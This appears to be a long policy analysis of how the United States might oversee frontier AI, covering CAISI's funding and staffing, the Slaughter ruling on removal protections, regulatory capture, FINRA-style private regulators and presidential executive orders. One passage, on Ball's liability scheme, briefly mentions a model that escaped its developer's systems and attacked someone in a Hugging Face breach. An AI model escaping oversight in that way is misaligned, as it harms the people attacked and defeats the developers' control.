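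OpenAI does not ask for an agency in the later document, but it concedes that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". This need for judgment is the argument for deciding case by case. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they help a user do, and a safeguard that works in a chat window may fail once the developer lets customers retrain the model. Anthropic's framework, which came eight days after OpenAI's, goes further. As Khan describes it, Anthropic proposes testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

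One argument for an expert agency is that it can see information that the government and companies keep secret. According to OpenAI's framework, the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. Testing whether a model can help with a nerve agent requires people who know how to make one, and the government does not want their knowledge in a public hearing. Companies also show evaluators things they would never publish. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see the systems' underlying capabilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

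The access is less complete than this suggests. According to Khan, evaluators need security clearances, and intelligence and defence agencies need channels for passing data to an office in the Commerce Department, but these arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. The agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, but the center's NIST page under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center's task as leading "unclassified evaluations". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

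Some supporters care more about who holds final authority than about expertise. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, accepts that the deepest technical knowledge sits inside the companies and that developers should contribute it. But it insists that "the final authority to set and enforce standards must be the government", because, it argues, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years, and no outside standard prevented them.

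### What CAISI can do now

In the invented example, the agency did better than Congress because it could tell how much testing each model needed. If it could not tell, and always cut three weeks from Congress's guess, it would repeat Congress's errors and add its own bias. Its average loss would be 33, against 24 for the fixed rule. So the case for delegating depends on whether the agency can assess the models it regulates.

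CAISI is the most likely candidate for the job. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These followed earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people in Washington widely consider its technical staff among the best in the city. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

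It does this on very little money. Congress appropriated $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. NIST describes the center's teams as "small". IFP puts the full annual cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the appropriation alone would pay for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing. According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts the loan.

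| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2026 | about $15 million |
| Ceiling in the House bill to put the center into law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | $26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |
| The Obernolte and Trahan draft, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |

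IFP based its $84 million estimate on the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center. The estimate includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and keep track of the field. The plan does not require review of new models. A statute that did would add work that IFP did not price, with deadlines and probably lawsuits. The president's request, which the administration prepared before Mythos came out, is close to the cost of the work without mandatory review.

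The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June would provide more money, $100 million, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters wanted to add funding, but a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million. Khan thinks the main constraint at $100 million would be people, because running tests takes far less computing than training a model, while the experts who design the tests can earn much more in industry.

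The center also lacks influence. It tested Anthropic's model days before the administration restricted it, but Transformer found that the evaluations seemed to have little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had competed to shape it. No company or official has a legal duty to act on the center's findings. OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. That may understate CAISI's work, since developers don't publish everything evaluators tell them.

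OpenAI's framework would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. The center could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release anyway "without penalty". Khan warns that this design "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If four companies finish new models in the same month, when review would be most useful, an overworked staff will miss some deadlines and those models will be released unexamined. Khan would either match funding to the workload or have a missed deadline trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

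An extension costs the developer money, and an agency could use one to stall a company it disfavours, so extensions would need a limit too. But a deadline that the agency lacks the staff to meet may be worse than no review, because the public would assume that the agency had checked the system.

### A regulator the president can fire

For most of a century, Congress had a standard way to give a regulator some independence from the White House. It created a bipartisan commission whose members the president could remove only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

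The case arose because Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who uses it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. The Court classed all three as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's general formula that an agency exercises such power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties".

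An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would easily fit that formula. Congress could still give it five members with staggered terms, but the president could dismiss any of them for refusing to approve a model. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

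Congress might still be able to protect the head of an institute from dismissal if the institute only tested models and published the results, since it would not be carrying out a mandate against anyone. This is a guess, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. The protection would be harder to defend if a failed test automatically stopped a release. The Court also left open how far Congress can protect inferior officers, who work under a cabinet secretary or another agency head. A CAISI director might count as one, because under the Obernolte and Trahan draft the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director.

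*Slaughter* changes less for CAISI than for a future commission, since the center never had this kind of protection. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, but the halt was not complete, since the center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

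In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were being asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible given how little either NIST or Congress has provided. Presidential control also has a democratic argument in its favor, since voters can more easily blame a president for a disaster than a commissioner they would struggle to name.

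The loss of independence still makes delegation less attractive. In the invented example, suppose an independent commission would always have allowed four weeks too few, for a loss of 16. An agency under presidential control allows one week too few under one president and seven too few under the next. The average shortfall is still four weeks, but the average loss is 25 because the loss grows faster than the error. That is slightly more than the loss of 24 if Congress fixed the time itself. Legislators who dislike big swings should therefore write more into the statute after *Slaughter* than before it.

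The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress can keep some control. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also prescribe procedures, require a quorum before a commission acts, or require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. But these tools can only slow or stop an agency, not make it act. A president who dislikes a regulator can even use a quorum rule to stop it from acting. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had removed a member, leaving it without a quorum.

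Dismissing the commissioners could help or hurt AI developers, depending on the default in the statute. It would stop every release if models need the commission's approval, but it would end the review if models are approved automatically when the commission doesn't act.

Congress would also find it hard to take the power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his regulatory authority, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Broad power granted to an AI agency in 2027 would pass to whoever wins the presidency in 2028, unless the statute set an end date.

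### The risk of capture

The usual objection to expert agencies is that the experts come from the industry and go back to it. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined the Food and Drug Administration as a possible template for regulating AI. It cites an estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to the industry on whether reviewers met their deadlines. The institute also notes that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation.

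The problem is worse in one respect for frontier AI than for the drug industry, which has far more companies. Only about five laboratories build frontier models, so almost anyone qualified to evaluate them has worked for one or may want to. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI design its methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan considers this the industry's most durable source of influence, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. A strict statute would not help much if the regulated companies had designed the test.

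Supporters reply that an agency can take information from companies without letting them decide. Khan suggests that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep final authorship. Rules on recusal and cooling-off periods would cover the staff. The AI Now Institute concedes that such rules can leave agencies unable to hire good people. A center that already struggles to match industry pay would soon have this problem.

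Khan argues that having so few developers also helps, because the government could do the assessments itself and avoid relying on auditors whom the companies pay. ARI wants the government to start that way because the private market for such audits barely exists, and to hand work over to private auditors gradually if a healthy market develops. Both arguments assume that the government will pay for the staff.

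### The charge of delay

Conservative critics put more weight on speed. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, praises the September accord because it "beats years of rulemaking" by agencies that move at a "far more glacial pace" than the technology. These critics can point to the rules Congress ordered in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, Khan notes, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Bills on frontier models contain phrases such as "critical safety incident" that could take just as long to define.

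An agency does not need a new rule for every decision. Once it has the power to issue orders or grant licences, it can decide about a single model in days. The Commerce Department showed this in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models, though in ARI's view it lacked a fair and clearly defined procedure. An agency can also issue non-binding guidance so that companies know what officials will look for.

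Some rules can also start much earlier than others. Khan considers transparency reports ready to adopt, because companies already publish them and California has a legal template. Measurements of self-improvement or loss of control need years of research, and faster rulemaking would not produce them any sooner. Khan therefore warns Congress against displacing state laws as soon as a federal statute passes, because neither the old rules nor the new ones would be working for some time afterwards.

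The objections about capture and delay also conflict. Public comment and written reasons take months, but they let outsiders see when a company has persuaded officials to weaken a standard. An agency that could rewrite its tests overnight would be faster but much easier for the best-informed company to influence.

### New York's oversight office

New York is about to try a small version of this approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, would house an office to oversee large frontier developers. The legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, file disclosure statements with the office and share the cost of running it. The office can write rules and will publish an annual report, while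 the attorney general brings any lawsuits. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The choice of New York's Department of Financial Services is relevant to the complaint about delay, because the department has written incident-reporting rules quickly before. In September 2016 it proposed cybersecurity rules for financial companies, including a duty to report certain incidents within 72 hours, and the rules took effect the following March. It had existing staff and a narrower field than the federal officials who have spent four years on rules for critical infrastructure. *Slaughter* does not apply to a state department, because the decision concerns the president's power over federal officers.

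However, the office will not test models before release, and it has no classified information to use in testing them. Its funding from developers resembles the FDA's fees, although the department has long charged banks and insurers in the same way. The office begins enforcing the act in January 2027. A federal statute that displaced state rules on frontier safety could end the experiment before it produced much evidence.

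## The case for private bodies under government supervision

CAISI cannot match industry salaries, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator. Supporters of private oversight think a private body under government supervision could avoid both problems. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

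### How FINRA works under the SEC

A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA, so its rules bind about 3,000 firms. FINRA's staff draft the rules and its board approves them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

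FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the longest reviews take about eight months. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though Thomas notes that it rarely does.

FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. They can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can punish a firm that refuses. The SEC inspects FINRA and may also inspect the firms directly.

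If a firm disputes a violation, FINRA's lawyers bring charges before a panel, normally one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC reviews the case afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty. An appeal to the SEC automatically pauses a fine or suspension, but an expelled firm normally has to stop trading during the appeal.

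### The proposals for AI

Thomas, a law graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in its policy framework in June. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. It proposes a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, that would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmark scores that it would update regularly.

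Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This wording would allow a developer to submit a model the day before launch. Fortune (2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests had met that standard. Making them compulsory would take an act of Congress.

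Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body he proposed running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The federal agency that Anthropic prefers would have compulsory powers from its first day (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

The White House was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it in July. Claims Journal (2026) noted that it was unclear how the regulator would be funded and what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time.

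Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump separately. They worried about who would choose the body's members, and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. Trump did not agree to set it up.

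OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead without the White House. OpenAI said on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Without a statute, no equivalent of the SEC would supervise such a body, and it could not compel Meta or xAI to join.

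Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, designed a voluntary scheme that would require a statute. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission licenses several private regulators. A developer may choose one and submit to its safety standards and a yearly audit. In exchange, people harmed when a user misuses the developer's model can no longer sue the developer for damages. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the regulator withdraws the developer's certification.

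The protection would not cover a model that escaped from its developer's systems and attacked someone, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the Hugging Face breach.

Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a private regulator's licence if it finds the regulator negligent, and every developer that the regulator certified would immediately lose its protection. Careful companies would then avoid a lax regulator. But the penalty might be too harsh to use. If one regulator had certified three of the five leading laboratories, the commission would have to expose all three to lawsuits because of what one of them did.

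A related idea has become law in California. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of a bill on IVOs. The January version would have created a state AI standards and safety commission. According to a California State Assembly committee document, the commission would have set two levels of standards for auditors to apply, a legal minimum and a more demanding one for emerging best practice. It would also have decided which auditors qualified as IVOs.

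Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9. By then its title no longer mentioned a commission, as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The law sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive, and a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

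| | FINRA | Hassabis | Thomas | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokers that serve the public | Frontier developers, by choice at first | All frontier developers | Developers that opt in |
| Who writes the standards | FINRA, with SEC approval | The standards body | The private body, with its supervisor's approval | Each licensed private regulator |
| Who inspects | FINRA and the SEC | The body, with federal agencies | The private body | The private regulator |
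| What failure costs | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, access to the US market | Extra testing, or suspension and large fines from the supervisor | Protection from lawsuits |
| Who can overturn a decision | The SEC, then a court | Left open | The body's board, the supervisor, then a court | Left open |

### Speed, skill and pay

Supporters argue that private experts can write rules faster because they already know the technology. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, makes this case and argues that federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI. A year earlier, the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA.

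A private body can draft rules quickly, but under the FINRA model it has to wait for approval. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter. If each update had to go through the SEC's procedure, the shortest review would take half the quarter, and an eight-month review would end after two more updates were due. Congress would have to separate the rules that need approval, such as the level of risk at which a model fails, from the test questions that technicians can change on their own.

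Thomas also expects a private body to write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop unless someone pushes it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard, but cannot punish an inadequate response. Thomas would let the supervisor of an AI body set a deadline and impose its own rule if the body missed it. The threat would work like the hammers in the 1984 waste law, except that industry would fear a rule written by officials rather than a ban.

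The argument about pay is more persuasive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire appropriation would pay for about ten. Congress could let an agency pay that much, but Thomas claims that it has never given a direct regulator the advantages of a private one. That slightly overstates the case, because Congress lets federal bank regulators pay more than the normal civil-service scale, and some of them are funded by fees from the banks. Still, none of them pays close to $1 million.

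The claim about skill is weaker. Ball argues that agencies adopt new technology slowly, while a private regulator could use AI to write tests and monitor developers. But he concedes that the American and British government institutes have found capable staff despite low pay and slow hiring, so he doesn't consider recruitment a problem unique to government.

Ball worries more that every industry AI threatens would lobby a single federal regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could all press it to slow the technology down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's answers. He would divide the power among several private regulators and limit their authority to physical harm and property damage. But Congress could set the same limits on a federal agency by statute.

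*Slaughter* gave supporters another reason to want a private body. Thomas wants its board to provide the independence that agency heads have lost. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could dismiss them.

This protection might not hold up in court. In 2002 Congress created a private non-profit board to oversee the auditors of public companies, with members appointed by the SEC. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal. Thomas's board would choose its own new members, which makes it look more private, but he suggests that the statute might name the first ones.

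### Money, access and secrets

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding with how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities failed. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), by a former Treasury official, also uses the history of finance to argue that private regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

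FINRA spreads its costs over some 3,000 firms, so no single firm can leave it short of money, but an AI body would depend on about five. Thomas would therefore put a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. Some of the money would still come from AI developers, since Google sells computing power too, but they could not withhold it after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from paying for decisions about what counts as safe, letting them fund only shared testing tools.

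Before 2008, banks could also take their business to another rating agency. Ball's competing regulators would give AI developers a similar option, with mass revocation as the main deterrent. A single compulsory body removes that option, so the FINRA model is safer than the regulatory market on this point.

A public majority on the board helps only if the public members stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which these members' interests gradually move toward the industry's. Thomas would require each new independent member to win separate majorities of the industry members and the sitting independent members. This gives the industry a veto over its overseers, which he defends by arguing that developers will respect people they helped choose. To address the worry about the three largest laboratories, he would have all member companies elect the industry's board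 members and let the supervising agency decide which companies must join.

An independent body also needs access to the models. Developers now usually grant it one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who propose multi-year contracts that combine funding with access and cover models the company uses only internally. OpenAI has taken a step toward this by signing agreements that let four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and they see only what it agrees each evaluation needs. Only a statute could give an examiner the right to ask for material the company would rather not show.

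Nguyen and colleagues point out that a test of a frontier model could easily produce a national-security secret, which a FINRA inspection has never done. The body would also have early access to every leading model, which would attract foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group of cleared intelligence officials who could advise on the tests but not write them. Results would be divided into three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details. They want these tiers defined at the start because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

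Clearances also affect who can join the body. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules but give them no vote and no part in sensitive testing. American companies would then write the terms on which their foreign competitors entered the market. This may be one reason Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to distrust the body unless those governments have seats on it.

Changing who pays for the tests would not make them better. Nguyen and colleagues think there is no settled science of measuring frontier models, and they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. Hassabis's plan depends on a model passing a test before release. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the compulsory second stage of his plan should wait for better measurements, even if it becomes politically possible sooner.

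### The 1975 expansion of SEC power

Congress left the stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves when it created the SEC in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

Private securities regulators did not do well enough, so in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change their rules and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects private AI regulators to come under closer federal control too. A private body that could block a product worth billions would attract demands for such control. Each new approval or appeal would reduce the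 speed that had justified using a private body.

Still, 41 years passed between the two laws, and FINRA continues to do most of the daily inspection. A private AI body that came under full government control after ten years could have done useful work while the government built up its own staff. The history is more worrying for people who want a permanent private regulator, because it would in effect become a government agency. ARI's plan to start with government assessments would avoid this problem.

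The Cato Institute proposes dividing FINRA's functions rather than copying the whole organization. Several small private evaluators would each work under an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. The private bodies could develop standards, test and audit, and a mixed public-private body might issue provisional certificates. A private decision to compel a developer to hand over evidence, impose a penalty or block a release could take effect only after a prompt review by a federal agency. Otherwise, only the agency could take those actions.

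This answers the argument from 1975 fairly well, because it gives the government the most coercive powers from the beginning, so nobody would need to take them away from a private body later. It would also exempt a model built for one purpose from tests unrelated to that purpose.

Staffing looks harder. The plan assumes that existing agencies have the expertise to supervise these evaluators, yet CISA did not get early access to Mythos. Several evaluators would also compete for the few people who can do this work. And because a general-purpose model can both write malware and explain a biological virus, its developer might need approval from every evaluator before releasing it.

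### What Congress may hand to private parties

The Constitution limits what Congress can delegate, and courts are stricter when the recipient is private. In the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935, Congress let the larger coal producers and the miners agree on maximum working hours that would also bind every competing producer. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* in 1936, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

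Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* in 1940 because, although private parties still did much of the work, the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices.

The Court applied the same test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies for a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, schools and poor households. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need each quarter. The Court found, by six votes to three, no unlawful delegation to the company, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates before setting the charge.

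These decisions concern general rules and rates. A private body may need closer supervision when it punishes a particular company. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker, of defying an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast procedure that would have put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in November 2024 that this was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had run out, but let the hearing go ahead. The court's decision was preliminary, and the court did not question FINRA's other powers.

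In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national horse-racing rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck the law down in November 2022 because the commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks, and another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the amended law in 2023.

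In July 2024, the Fifth Circuit upheld the amended law's rulemaking provisions but struck down its enforcement provisions, because the authority could investigate, search and charge people before any official became involved. The Sixth Circuit had ruled that it was enough for the commission to be able to review the penalties afterwards. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision and an Eighth Circuit decision in the authority's favor, and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

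An AI statute could avoid the disagreement on most points by requiring the supervising agency to approve the private body's rules, letting the agency rewrite them, and requiring it to review any serious penalty before the penalty took effect. That would satisfy even the Fifth Circuit's reading, except that the body's power to search a company's records would remain open to legal challenge unless the agency authorized each search.

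### A board refuses to certify a model

In a hypothetical case, a developer submits a new model 30 days before its planned release. The private body's staff conclude that the model gives a beginner too much help with a dangerous virus, and the board refuses to certify it.

If certification is voluntary, the developer can release the model without it, though customers and insurers may stay away. The constitutional limit on delegation hardly matters here, but antitrust law does, because some board members represent competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people linked to one manufacturer used the society's safety code to make a rival's boiler device look dangerous. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. An exemption that also covered a board vote to disadvantage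 a rival would go too far.

If the law requires certification, the same vote keeps the model off the market. Following *Alpine*, a court could well hold that the refusal can't take effect until the government has reviewed it. The developer's position is somewhat weaker than Alpine's, because the developer would lose a launch date and Alpine would have lost its whole business. A court might therefore allow a short wait for review. The safest statute would make the board's vote a recommendation and leave the decision to the agency. The agency would need enough staff to examine the evidence, because an official who approved every refusal unread would make the arrangement more like the one in *Carter Coal*.

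Congress would also have to decide what happens while the agency makes its decision. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for the review, a rule on whether the developer may release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal, and a designated federal court for the final challenge. If a model might help someone make a virus, a reasonable temporary rule would let the developer release it only to a small group of vetted customers. A public release would make the review pointless, since nobody could undo the help people had already got from the model.

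If the most important test result is classified, the developer may not be able to see the evidence against its model. The statute could let lawyers with clearances read it, as happens in some national-security cases, but the engineers who could explain or fix the fault might still not be allowed to see it.

The agency's review also lets the president intervene. If the Commerce Department supervises the board, the president can tell the secretary to overrule the board's refusal and dismiss a secretary who will not. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, but the constitutional rule gives the final decision to an official whom the president controls. The board would remain independent only in its findings. These could still matter a good deal if the law required the board to publish them, because a president who released the model would then be doing so despite a public warning.

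## The case for voluntary agreements and presidential action

Some people would skip the private board and start with the president, who would make agreements with the companies and use the powers he already has while Congress waits. Donald Trump and the Republican leaders of the House are the most prominent defenders of this approach.

### The reasons for waiting

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on NBC on September 13 that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. Congress may need decades to remove a bad rule written in a hurry, as it did with the Delaney Clause, while a president can correct a bad order within a day.

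The administration worries more about competition, especially with China. In his June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump said, "We refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also wrote on social media that it was not overseeing models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

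How much a law would help China depends on what it requires. A duty to report incidents takes staff time but doesn't delay releases. A mandatory month-long review would delay sales by a month, though the developer could keep training its next model. The concern about China is a much stronger argument against the open-ended pause in the Sanders and Casar bill than against a reporting duty.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting the largest companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that gives them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A start-up can't afford the large compliance department that Google can. Congress can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its revenue threshold.

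Few people in this camp reject legislation forever, so much of the dispute is about when to legislate and how much. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), Liz O'Bagy of the industry lobby TechNet opposes "broad, fear-driven regulation" but wants Congress to pass a light national law soon, with technical standards from NIST. The White House had already sent Congress a framework for such a law when she wrote in April.

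### Three measures without a new statute

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Early government access to some models, by choice | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Nothing under the order |
| White House accord, September 29 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the board committee | No formal penalty |
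| Super Intelligence Force's demand, October 9 | Immediate disclosure of incidents and repair of the harm | The force, with the government bodies affected | No stated penalty |

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on May 21 but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly came after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set the early-access period at 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The final order limits it to 30.

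Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Some summaries instead count the 30 days back from public release, which comes later. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

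The order expressly rules out reading this scheme as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a company that the government left off its list of trusted partners could not go to court under the order.

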